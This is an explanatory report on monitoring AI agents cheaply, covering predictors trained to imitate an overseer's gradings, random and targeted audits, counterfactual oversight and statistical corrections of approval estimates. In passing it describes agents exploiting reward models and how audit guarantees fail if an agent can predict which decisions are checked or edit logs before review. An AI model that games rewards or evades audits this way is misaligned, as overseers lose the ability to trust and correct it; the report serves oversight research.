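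More examples would probably not have helped much. *AltRA-Test* (2026) varied the number of examples in a model judge's prompt from zero to fifteen and measured whether the model could replace a human annotator. In most cases, going beyond three to five examples changed the result little. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives rubrics from small numbers of preference pairs, and says it needs little data because most human preferences rest on a few criteria. If that is right, a few examples are enough for a prompt to list nearly everything the overseer cares about. But a longer list of criteria does not make a model better at noticing the plot holes it has been told to penalize.

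### Changing the predictor's parameters

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new examples, which changes its weights. Ye and Benton fine-tuned the predictor to reproduce the expert's complete gradings, including the critique, the deliberation and the score. They first used gradings of the untrained agent's work. Then, at fixed intervals during the agent's training, they collected gradings of its latest work and fine-tuned the predictor again. The schedules differed mainly in how many gradings they used.

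| Setting and schedule | Gradings at the start | Gradings per update | Agent's training steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

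For stories, the heavy schedule closed the gap with a third as many gradings as direct training, and the lighter ones closed about 80% of it with as few as a twentieth as many. For research plans, fine-tuning closed the whole gap with a tenth as many. The ultra-light schedule made up for having few gradings by going through each batch nine times instead of three. The lighter schedules fell short partly because training became unstable in later rounds, which better settings might have prevented.

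These results are far better than the rubrics achieved, but fine-tuning needs more answers to get started. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of gradings made it agree less with the expert than it had before. Agreement rose above its original level only with more data and repeated training passes, so Ye and Benton recommend a first batch in the thousands.

The same difficulty appears with plain verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took language models that choose the better of two responses and adapted them to the standards of 17 public datasets. Some of these datasets contain human preferences, and others contain AI preferences or benchmark results. Fine-tuning on 256 labels from each dataset changed the accuracy of four models by −2.1 to +1.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning on all the training data, about 37,500 pairs, raised accuracy by 1.6 to 9.2 points.

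When labels are scarce, Cao and colleagues suggest leaving the language model as it is and learning only how much weight to give its observations. The model first compares the two responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. A simple statistical formula then combines the results:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here each d records which response has more of one quality, each w is the importance of that quality, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The labels determine only b and the 87 values of w, while fine-tuning can adjust millions of parameters or more. With 256 labels per dataset, this method raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points and did better than fine-tuning on all four models, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four with the full data.

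The method works because the models in the study usually agreed about the separate qualities even when they preferred different responses. They agreed less about qualities that were difficult to judge. When two models preferred different responses, they agreed about factual accuracy in only 64% of cases, and changing the weights cannot correct a model's errors about the facts.

### Critiques without scores, and scores without critiques

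Ye and Benton also tested which parts of an expert's grading the predictor needs. In one version, they showed the predictor a story and the expert's critique, but not the expert's score, and asked it to grade the story. They discarded any grading that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the predictor to produce the remaining ones from the story alone. In a second version, they showed it the expert's deliberation and score as well as the critique.

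Both versions recovered about 80% of the gap with the same amount of expert data as the ultra-light schedule, whose predictor had copied the expert's gradings directly. The score may have added so little because it mostly followed from the critique. The expert was instructed to write the critique first and base the score on it, and a reader who knows what is wrong with a story, and how seriously, can roughly guess its score. This is convenient for human overseers, who can describe a fault without having to decide on an exact score.

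The predictor did much worse when trained on scores without critiques. Ye and Benton gave Qwen3-8B a *scalar head*, a small added component that converts the model's internal representation of a text into one number, without written reasoning. They trained it on only the scores from as many gradings as the heavy schedule used. The agent reached overoptimization within 200 steps. Each update with fresh scores made the predictor agree with the expert again, but it diverged again just as fast. The predictor trained on complete gradings remained reliable for the full 800 steps between updates.

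The weaker predictor in this comparison had no critiques to learn from and could not reason before scoring. Ye and Benton did not test a predictor that reasons but learns only from scores, so we cannot tell how much each difference mattered.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In two other studies, the advantage of reasoning reward models over those with a scalar output depends on model size. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared average accuracy across seven tests. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scalar models were more accurate. A scalar model with 70 billion parameters did only a little better than the small ones, averaging 71.8%, while a reasoning model with 32 billion averaged 73.0%. *Think Twice* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning reward models do better than scalar ones only above about 14 billion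 parameters.

A predictor can also write out its reasoning and leave the final number to a small component trained to produce it. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a scalar head that took a model's written reasoning as input ranked responses much better than the model's own verdict did.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test may still be a poor guide to how well it trains an agent. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large reference judge on Reddit users' votes on short stories. They used its choices to train smaller judges, some of which reasoned before answering and some of which answered at once, and then used the smaller judges to train story-writing models. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched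 settings, the story-writing models trained by the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. Even among reasoning judges, a version that agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time trained a better story-writing model than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

This seems to contradict Ye and Benton, who found the reasoning predictor far more robust. One difference is that Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for the right verdict, while Ye and Benton taught theirs to follow the expert's critique. Raychev and colleagues think a judge trained only on verdicts may learn arguments that fit the training examples and fail on new kinds of story, but they did not test this.

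Their main result also has weaknesses. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and the reference judge was an answer-only model from the same family. When the researchers asked a different model to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. Stories could also receive high ratings without being varied. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the answer-only side's writer began with the same line.

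Reward models that output a single number don't always fail quickly. Asghari and colleagues achieved their tenfold saving with such models, though they updated them very often and their simulated overseer was itself a reward model of this kind. But *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic conversation, found that an agent badly exploited a scalar reward model, while training with a reasoning reward model stayed stable. When the overseer can supply critiques, the evidence favors a reasoning predictor that learns from them, at least for models large enough to reason well. The choice is much less clear if the overseer gives only verdicts.

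### Estimating whether a predictor can guide training

Testing a predictor by training an agent with it is expensive, so Ye and Benton looked for a way to measure a predictor's quality beforehand. Their measure depends on how the training works. For each task, the agent produces several outputs and the predictor scores them all. An output's *advantage* is its score minus the average score for the same task. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

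Suppose that one training step changes the probability of each output by

change in probability = η × current probability × predicted advantage

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. To find the effect on the expert's average score, multiply each change in probability by the expert's score for that output and add up the results. This gives η times the average of the expert's score multiplied by the predicted advantage. For each task, the predicted advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's average score for the task makes no difference to the result. The expert's score can then give way to the expert's advantage:

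change in expert's average score ≈ η × average of (expert's advantage × predicted advantage)

If the two kinds of advantage tend to have the same sign, the step should improve the agent's work by the expert's standards. To put predictors on a common scale, Ye and Benton divided each task's average product by the standard deviations of the two advantages, then averaged over tasks. The result, called the *advantage correlation*, runs from −1 to 1.

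Suppose the expert scores four stories on one topic 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the predictor scores them 50, 70, 60 and 80. The expert's advantages are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the predictor's are −15, 5, −5 and 15. The products average 100, and each set of advantages has a variance of 125, so the correlation is 100 / 125, or 0.8. The predictor's scores average 10 points too low, but this does not affect the correlation, which depends only on how the stories compare with others on the same topic. An ordinary correlation between all the scores could be misleading, because a predictor might do well on it by recognizing which topics lead to good stories, even if it could not tell a good story from a bad one on the same topic.

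When Ye and Benton compared predictors made in similar ways, the one with the higher advantage correlation was usually the better choice. The correlation was less reliable as a forecast, because sometimes it was positive and the expert's scores fell anyway. Estimates built on the same reasoning overwhelmingly predicted improvement even while the agent was getting worse. Ye and Benton suggest that this happens because the formula assumes small, gradual changes, while quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. The correlation also falls during training as the agent moves away from the work the predictor learned from, so measuring it once at the start is not enough.

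A reliable measurement takes about 1,000 expert gradings. Different rubrics for the same task varied by around 0.1 in their correlation with the expert, and a small sample cannot consistently detect differences of that size. If the overseer needs half an hour per case, 1,000 gradings would take 500 hours, more than most teams could spend choosing between two predictors. The measure also requires several outputs for the same task, so it suits reward models better than approval predictors, which are usually given one proposed action at a time.

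### Evidence from human critiques

In Ye and Benton's experiments, Claude Opus both supplied the expert feedback and measured the improvement, and no human expert graded anything. The results therefore show how little feedback an agent needs to learn to satisfy Claude Opus, whose judgments may be easier for a smaller language model to imitate than a person's. This is a particular concern for the research plans, where Anthropic made both models. The study was also small, covering two tasks and two agents with only one or two training runs for each method, and runs with identical data could differ noticeably.

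A model can also overlook what matters to people. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared responses that a model revised with and without feedback from users. The revisions made without feedback fixed the problem less often, but a model judge preferred them in most settings.

Studies with critiques written by people support the main idea, but the gains are smaller. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two AI responses and explained why. They found that reasoning reward models often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose the right response, and one smaller model did so in 44%. A model can often guess correctly between two answers, and training on the verdict alone rewards a correct guess as much as a sound judgment.

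To correct this, Wang and colleagues gave their reward model a bonus when it chose the right response and its main arguments matched those of the human critique. For data without human critiques, a second model predicted whether the reward model had earned the bonus. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 73.8%, compared with 71.3% when training on verdicts alone. The paper reports an average of 64.8% over all seven tests, up from 61.6%, but its seven individual scores average 63.4%. When the researchers gave the bonus only where human critiques existed and used verdicts alone elsewhere, the model did worse than with no critiques at all.

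Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, got more out of the same kind of data. They had 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques. From each critique, a language model extracted the points that a good assessment of those two responses should make. A helper model learned to write such lists for the other 48,000 comparisons, and a second helper checked the reward model's assessments against them. If an assessment covers m points correctly, omits u and gets e wrong, its quality is

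2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An assessment with three correct points, one omission and one mistake scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model received this score as a bonus on top of the reward for a correct verdict. A mistake lowers the score more than an omission does, which discourages the model from padding its assessments with guesses.

Average accuracy across seven tests rose from 65.9% with verdicts alone to 69.2% for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter model. Simply fine-tuning the smaller model to imitate the human critiques lowered its accuracy slightly, from 62.9% before any training to 61.4%. Agents trained with the improved reward model also scored higher on three tests of chatbot responses than agents trained with the verdict-only version.

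*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that machine learning experts preferred the research plans a model wrote after training with rubric-based rewards to those it wrote before, in 70% of their judgments. Their average score rose more modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts judged only the finished plans, so the study does not show how few expert critiques such training needs.

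Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 verdicts and raised the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. The reward model improved as the number of critiques grew. At ten minutes each, 12,000 critiques would take one overseer 2,000 hours, on top of the time needed for the verdicts.

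## Choosing which cases still go to the overseer

The overseer audits only 200 of the agent's 10,000 daily decisions, so what we can learn about the other 9,800 depends on which 200 are chosen. The overseer's answers can be used to measure how often the predictor is wrong, to improve it, or to stop a particular mistake before it does harm. Random selection is the safest choice for measurement. For the other two purposes, it can help to pick cases where the predictor is unsure, where several predictors disagree, or where a mistake would have serious consequences, though the evidence for this is mixed.

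### Random checks that the agent cannot foresee

Christiano called his version of random checking *counterfactual oversight*. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system flips a biased coin each time it needs a person's judgment. A person considers the case only if the coin comes up heads, which has a small probability, say 0.001%. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would answer if it came up heads, and acts on that prediction. At this rate, the agent with 10,000 decisions a day would consult its overseer once every ten days on average.

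Like Arthur in the 2014 essay, the system acts on a prediction of the overseer's answer, so the real answer can come long after the action and can come from a whole committee. Christiano gave two reasons to keep the probability of asking the overseer above zero. A person who steps in once a century may forget what the job is, and a weak predictor needs real answers to learn from.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains what the random draw guarantees. Teams usually label a dataset, train a model on it and put the model to work, where it meets cases unlike the ones it learned from. Under counterfactual oversight, any case at work may become a training case, and the draw takes place after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict the draw, its behavior cannot depend on it, so

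P(mistake, if checked) = P(mistake, if not checked)

Even an agent that would behave badly when unobserved cannot act on that tendency. If 3% of the checked decisions are mistakes, about 3% of the unchecked ones are too, within sampling error.

The guarantee fails if the agent can predict the draw. An agent could learn the pattern if audits cover every fifty-first decision, or only decisions made in office hours. The guarantee also fails if the agent learns the result of the draw while it can still edit the logs that the overseer will read. Otherwise, modest precautions are enough. Christiano doubted that researchers would ever need cryptographically secure random numbers, and expected the full scheme to be more than most cases require. He valued it mainly as evidence that a solution with fairly little overhead exists even for very powerful systems.

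### Rare mistakes

The checked cases represent the rest on average, but they may not include any example of a rare mistake. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1 decision in 1,000. The chance that n random checks find at least one such mistake is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 decisions is wrongly approved, a daily audit of 200 randomly chosen decisions has an 18% chance of including at least one wrong approval. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks, or 15 days of audits. In those 15 days the agent makes 150,000 decisions, about 150 of them wrongly approved.

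Learning from random checks is slow for the same reason. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* points out that if a system receives feedback on 1% of its decisions, an average of 99 bad decisions go uncorrected before the overseer sees one. With a 2% audit, the average is 49. A team can tolerate 49 clumsy sentences but not 49 deleted databases. If the agent caused a disaster once in a million decisions, there would be one about every 100 days, and the overseer would see one in the 2% audit about every 14 years, after the damage was done.

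Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* proposes that, before each episode of training, developers search for situations in which the agent would do something catastrophic. They add each one to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again until they find no more. The number of possible situations grows exponentially, so nobody can search them all. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the related problem of estimating the chance of catastrophic behavior when a detector for it exists but needs too much compute to run on every output.

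A simpler measure is to check the kinds of action that could do the most damage more often. Suppose 300 of the day's 10,000 decisions delete or overwrite data, and the team guesses that most wrong approvals are among them. The table shows the chance that 200 checks find at least one of the day's ten wrong approvals.

| How the team spends 200 checks | If eight of the ten mistakes are deletions | If none of them is |
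|---|---|---|
| All at random | 18% | 18% |
| All on deletions | Over 99% | 0% |
| 100 on deletions, 100 on the rest | 96% | 10% |

If a team guesses that most mistakes involve deletions and checks only those, it will never learn that its guess was wrong. By checking a mixture of cases, the team can also find mistakes elsewhere, and it loses little if the guess was right.

### Asking where the predictor is unsure

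*Uncertainty sampling* favors cases where the predicted probability of approval, p, is close to 50%. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, measure uncertainty for yes-or-no answers as

u = 2 × the smaller of p and 1 − p

The value of u is 1 when p is 50%, 0.2 when p is 90%, and 0.02 when p is 99%. If the chance of selection is proportional to u, a case at 50% is 50 times as likely to reach the overseer as a case at 99%.

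The method therefore tends to miss confident errors. A predictor that has learned from hundreds of approved log deletions may give a 99% chance of approval to one that would break the billing system. These errors are also the most dangerous at run time, because the agent goes ahead when the predictor is confident, while an unsure prediction can prompt a question to the overseer.

The predictor may give a probability near 50% because the overseer finds two options almost equally good, or because its training data contained nothing like the case. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that a better judge helps mainly with unfamiliar cases, so they select cases by a measure of distance from the training data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead recommends selecting near-ties, arguing that the most ambiguous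 pairs are the most informative, and reports consistent improvements over existing methods. Near-ties show where the overseer's preference switches from one option to the other, but only if the overseer answers them consistently.

Another way to find unfamiliar cases is to train several predictors and see where they disagree. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, fitted ten small networks that all took their input from the same language model. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 responses, and the system chose two for a simulated person to compare. One rule chose the pair whose outcome the networks disagreed about most, which can waste questions on responses that earlier answers have already shown to be poor. A second rule, double Thompson sampling, takes the favorite response of one randomly chosen network and then the favorite of another, so both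 responses have some chance of being the best. It did better than the first rule and needed far fewer answers than choosing pairs at random.

Disagreement can miss confident errors too. Ten predictors trained on the same hurried approvals may all approve the deletion that breaks the billing system.

### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

Targeted checks misstate the predictor's overall error rate unless the team corrects for how it chose the cases. Suppose the agent carried out 1,000 approved actions, and the predictor was unsure about 100 of them and confident about 900. The overseer checks 50 from each group and finds 10 mistakes among the unsure cases and 1 among the confident ones. That is 11 mistakes in 100 checks, but the predictor's overall error rate is probably much lower than 11%, because half of the checks went to the 10% of cases it was unsure about.

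Weighting each label by one over its chance of selection corrects this. Each unsure case had a 1 in 2 chance, so it represents 2 cases, while each confident case had a 1 in 18 chance and represents 18. The estimated number of mistakes is 10 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 38, or 3.8% of the 1,000 actions.

Zrnic and Candès combine this weighting with the predictions themselves:

estimated rate = average over all cases of [f + (y − f) × s / π]

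Here f is the predicted answer, y is the overseer's answer, π is the chance of selection, and s is 1 for a checked case and 0 for any other. The formula starts from the prediction and uses the checked cases to correct it. In the example, f is 0 for every approved action because the predictor expected no mistakes, y is 1 for a mistake, and the result is again 3.8%. Averaged over many draws, the estimate is right even if the predictor is bad, provided every case has some chance of selection. A good predictor makes the estimate more precise. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than a classical estimate without predictions.

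The prediction can also be a probability instead of a yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares the two and favors probabilities for estimates that combine AI labels with human judgments of a sample, such as 300 comments from a collection of 2,974.

The estimate is most precise when the chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error in that kind of case. Nobody knows that size in advance, and a confident error can make the estimate much less precise. A mistake with only a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 mistakes if the overseer sees it and as none otherwise. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) demonstrated this in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* with a survey on Joe Biden's political messaging. When they trained the predictor on little data, choosing people by its uncertainty gave a less precise estimate than choosing the same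 number at random. Confidence scores from GPT-4o caused a similar problem when they estimated, for example, how many news headlines contained misinformation.

They recommend a mixture of targeted and random choice. In its simplest form,

chance of selection = (1 − ρ) × targeted chance + ρ × random chance

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. They choose ρ by estimating how noisy the result would be at each value, with an allowance for errors in that estimate. With enough data and a good estimate of ρ, the mixture is at least as precise as either method alone. Their preferred version multiplies powers of the two chances instead of adding them, but the simple form has a convenient property. In a 2% audit with ρ at one half, every case has at least a 1% chance of selection, so no label can represent more than 100 cases.

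### Dividing the labels between people and AI

Instead of leaving unselected cases to the predictor alone, a team can have a general-purpose AI model label them and keep people for the hard ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested such a scheme on pairs of responses:

1. GPT-4o picks the better response in every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. Researchers fit a reward model to these labels. For each pair, they subtract the reward of the rejected response from the reward of the chosen one.
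3. If the difference is large and positive, the label fits the general pattern and stands. If it is strongly negative, the label is probably wrong, and the system reverses it without asking anyone. People judge pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones.
4. Researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the AI labels that fit the pattern best. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with a new batch of human labels.

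The team tried this on about 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses and 93,000 pairs of summaries. For the chatbot responses, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with roughly 9,700 human labels (6% of the pairs). For the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the pairs. The gain in accuracy per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs for the chatbot responses, and 5.3 times as large for the summaries.

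The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels in this study, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. They did this because both datasets contain many annotation errors, and a chatbot trained on the altered labels performed better. The 6% figure therefore applies to an overseer whose answers a reward model has already made more consistent, and real answers would probably be harder to predict.

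The results also depended on how the team used the human labels. In a test with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the first labeler, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy on the chatbot pairs after five rounds. When the team neither repeated human labels nor removed doubtful AI labels, accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels. Neither step appears in the paper's description of the random baseline, so part of the advantage over random choice may come from these steps rather than from the choice of cases.

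Targeting helps more directly when the new answer replaces the prediction. Xu, Lu and colleagues used a reward model for comparisons where its uncertainty was low and sent the others to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate reasoning model. They suggest that the most uncertain cases could likewise go to human annotators. On RM-Bench, a test in which differences of style can mislead a judge, the reward model alone was right in 68.0% of comparisons and DeepSeek-R1 in 88.1%.

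| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy when the most uncertain cases go | Accuracy when random cases go |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Sending a random 44% of the cases closed 45% of the gap between the two models, while sending the most uncertain 44% closed 69%. The uncertainty-based run took 15% longer because its cases were harder. People also need longer for hard cases, so the share of questions saved can overstate the share of hours saved.

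Other systems use more elaborate rules for dividing the work. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned router to decide which comparisons go to people and which to an AI model. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that labels items for an e-commerce business under written rules. The system decides which items to automate, which need longer reasoning from a model, and which go to people. The paper recommends starting with a fixed budget for human review and using the reviewers' answers to improve the prompts and rules. It treats the human answer as correct, but acknowledges that reviewers can disagree about subjective rules.

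### Why targeted choice sometimes gains nothing

Ye and Benton compared three choices of material for the predictor's prompt, drawn from about 100 stories: random stories, stories on which ten gradings by the predictor varied most, and stories on which the predictor and the expert disagreed most. No method made the predictor agree better with the expert than the others did. Two prompts made from the same stories differed more than the methods did on average. Choosing by disagreement would not have saved any expert time, since the expert had to grade every candidate first.

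*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its targeted method gave no consistent advantage over random choice and took about 20 times as long per cycle. The method did help with one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed under random choice. But it picked pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, the opposite of near-ties, so its failure is weak evidence against *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. The study also covered only models of up to seven billion parameters.

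Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the answers are used. When DeepSeek-R1's verdict replaces a doubtful prediction, it corrects a likely error immediately. An answer used as training data helps only if it improves predictions in other cases, and an answer about an ordinary case may do this as well as one about a difficult case. The number of answers also matters, since Ye and Benton's prompts each used only five to ten gradings, too few to distinguish the effect of better selection from the variation between prompts.

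The frequency of mistakes probably matters even more. Almost any short story has faults a predictor can learn from, so a random sample contains many useful examples. But if only 1 action in 1,000 is unacceptable, a random sample of 200 actions will usually contain no unacceptable ones. Targeting should therefore help an approval predictor more than it helped in these experiments, though none of the experiments tested a predictor on such rare mistakes.

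Most of the experiments also used AI models in place of people. People are likely to be least consistent on close calls, so targeted questions could be less useful in practice than in the studies that favor them.

A team that runs an approval predictor and can ask the overseer 200 questions a day might reasonably use 100 on random cases, 60 on the most damaging kinds of action, and 40 on cases where the predictor is unsure or several predictors disagree. The random cases also let the team test the other choices. If the uncertain cases reveal no more mistakes per question than the random ones after a few weeks, the team can use those 40 questions on other kinds of cases.

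## Measuring agreement with the overseer from few labels

The cheapest test of a predictor is to compare its answers with the ones the overseer gives in audits anyway. Suppose one day's audit of 200 randomly chosen decisions produces these counts:

| | Overseer approves | Overseer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor approves | 168 | 12 |
| Predictor refuses | 4 | 16 |

The predictor and the overseer agree on 184 of the 200 cases, or 92%. But the overseer approved 172 of the 200, so a predictor that approved everything would score 86%. More worryingly, the predictor would have approved 12 of the 28 actions the overseer refused, or 43%.

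### When most answers are yes

*Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, makes an allowance for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The overseer approves 86% of cases and the predictor 90%. If their answers were unrelated, both would approve 0.86 × 0.90 = 77.4% of cases and both would refuse 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4%, so they would agree on 78.8%. They actually agree on 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or about 0.62, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

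A predictor that approves everything has a kappa of 0, which describes it better than its 86% agreement. But kappa also changes with the share of refusals, so it is a poor way to compare predictors on different kinds of work. Suppose the predictor moves to a job where the overseer refuses only 1% of actions, and it still catches 57% of the refusals and passes 98% of the acceptable actions. Agreement rises to 97% and kappa falls to 0.28, although the predictor is no better or worse than before.

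The two rates that stayed fixed in that example have names. *Sensitivity* is the share of the overseer's approvals that the predictor also approves, here 168 / 172 or 97.7%. *Specificity* is the share of the overseer's refusals that the predictor also refuses, here 16 / 28 or 57.1%. Together they determine how the predictor distorts the approval rate:

predicted rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

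If the true rate changes, the predicted rate changes by only a fraction of that amount, equal to sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). In the example J is 0.55, so if the overseer's approval rate fell by 10 points, the predictor's would fall by 5.5.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend J for choosing an AI judge, a language model that grades outputs in a person's place. They suggest reporting it as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J and is 77% in the earlier example. In a test set they describe, 83 of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. One judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable outputs, while another caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to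 75%).

Collot and colleagues wanted to compare models by how often they misbehave, and for that purpose missed violations and false alarms matter equally, but they seldom do for an approval predictor. The first judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms. That trade is well worth making if a violation can destroy a database and a false alarm takes a minute to clear, but it may not be if each false alarm stops a factory line. A team should therefore report both rates and decide for itself how much weight to give each kind of error.

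Either rate can be very uncertain. The 43% rate of missed refusals comes from only 28 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 61%. To narrow that to 10 points either way, the team would need about 95 refusals, which would take about 670 random cases at the current refusal rate. The interval for overall agreement is narrower, 87% to 95%, because it rests mostly on approvals, so it gives little reassurance about refusals.

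### Estimating the approval rate

A team often wants to know what share of the agent's actions the overseer would approve, perhaps to compare this month's agent with last month's. Suppose the predictor approves 90% of 10,000 decisions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct such a figure using the cases that a person has also judged:

estimated rate = average prediction over all cases + average of (overseer's answer − prediction) over the judged cases

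Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The overseer's answer minus the predictor's is −1 in the 12 cases that only the predictor approved, +1 in the 4 that only the overseer approved, and 0 in the rest. The average difference is −8 / 200, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 86%. This is Zrnic and Candès's formula for targeted audits, simplified for audits that select every decision with equal probability.

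The 200 answers alone also give 86%, so the predictions have improved only the precision of the estimate. Its standard error is

√(variance of (answer − prediction) / judged cases + variance of predictions / all cases)

The differences have a variance of 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784, and the predictions have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is √(0.0784 / 200 + 0.09 / 10,000), or 2.0 percentage points. The overseer's answers have a variance of 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. Without the predictor, the standard error would be √(0.1204 / 200), or 2.45 points, and the overseer would have to judge 300 cases instead of 200 to reduce it to 2.0 points.

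The extra precision comes from knowing how typical the 200 cases were. If the predictor had approved 92% of all decisions but only 90% of the audited ones, the audit would probably have included a slightly higher share of doubtful cases than the full set, and the formula would have raised the estimate to 88%.

Predictions can also make the estimate worse. Imagine replacing the predictor with a coin that approves 90% of cases at random. The formula still gives the right answer on average, but the standard error rises to 3.3 points, as if the team had thrown away 87 of its 200 labels. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, addresses this by multiplying the predictions by a weight that depends on how well they track the human answers:

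estimated rate = average answer over the judged cases + λ × (average prediction over all cases − average prediction over the judged cases)

A λ of 1 gives the original formula, and a λ of 0 ignores the predictor. The best value in the example is about 0.72, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points, the same as 330 labels would give without the predictor. For the coin, the best value is 0.

For the correction to be accurate, the overseer must above all judge a random sample of the current cases. If the overseer judges only actions that users complained about, or actions from an earlier version of the agent, the correction of 4 points applies to those actions and may be badly wrong for the rest. Targeted samples need the weights described in the section on choosing cases.

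The team must also correct the predictor using labels it was not trained on, because the predictor would make fewer mistakes on its training cases than on new ones. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the same labels for training and correction by training several predictors, each on all but one portion of the labels, and measuring each predictor's errors on the portion left out of its training. This gave consistently more precise results than setting aside a fixed share of the labels for training.

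Finally, the predictor, including its prompt, has to be the same for the judged cases and all the others. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that the mix of examples in an AI judge's prompt can change its approval rate. When most of the examples were approvals, the judge's approval rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on one set of questions about videos and 19.5 points higher on another, and it agreed with people no better. An equal excess of refusals had no such effect. A team that fills its prompt with random cases from an overseer who approves 86% of the time could run into this problem. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over several selections of them. A team that changes its prompt has to run the new version on the judged cases too, but the overseer doesn't have to judge them again.

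*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) applies the method to a small sample, using the example of a student who tests whether an instruction to write plainly improves a chatbot's answers. The AI judge gives longer answers higher scores, and the instruction makes answers shorter, so the judge's scores hide the improvement. The student grades 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them, then uses the differences between these grades and the judge's scores to correct the judge's scores. The case was constructed for demonstration, and the paper recommends more rigorous human labels for scientific work. A tired or careless overseer also adds errors that no formula can detect.

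Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, instead starts with the precision a study needs and calculates how many human ratings it must collect. Kim uses AI ratings to supplement human ones and, like Zrnic and Candès, assigns more human ratings to the kinds of cases that AI predicts poorly.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for medical screening tests, solves the equation for the predicted rate backward:

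estimated rate = (predicted rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.90 + 0.571 − 1) / 0.548, or 86% again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI judges and gives a formula for its uncertainty that includes the uncertainty in the two error rates. Here the formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points, larger than with the 200 labels alone.

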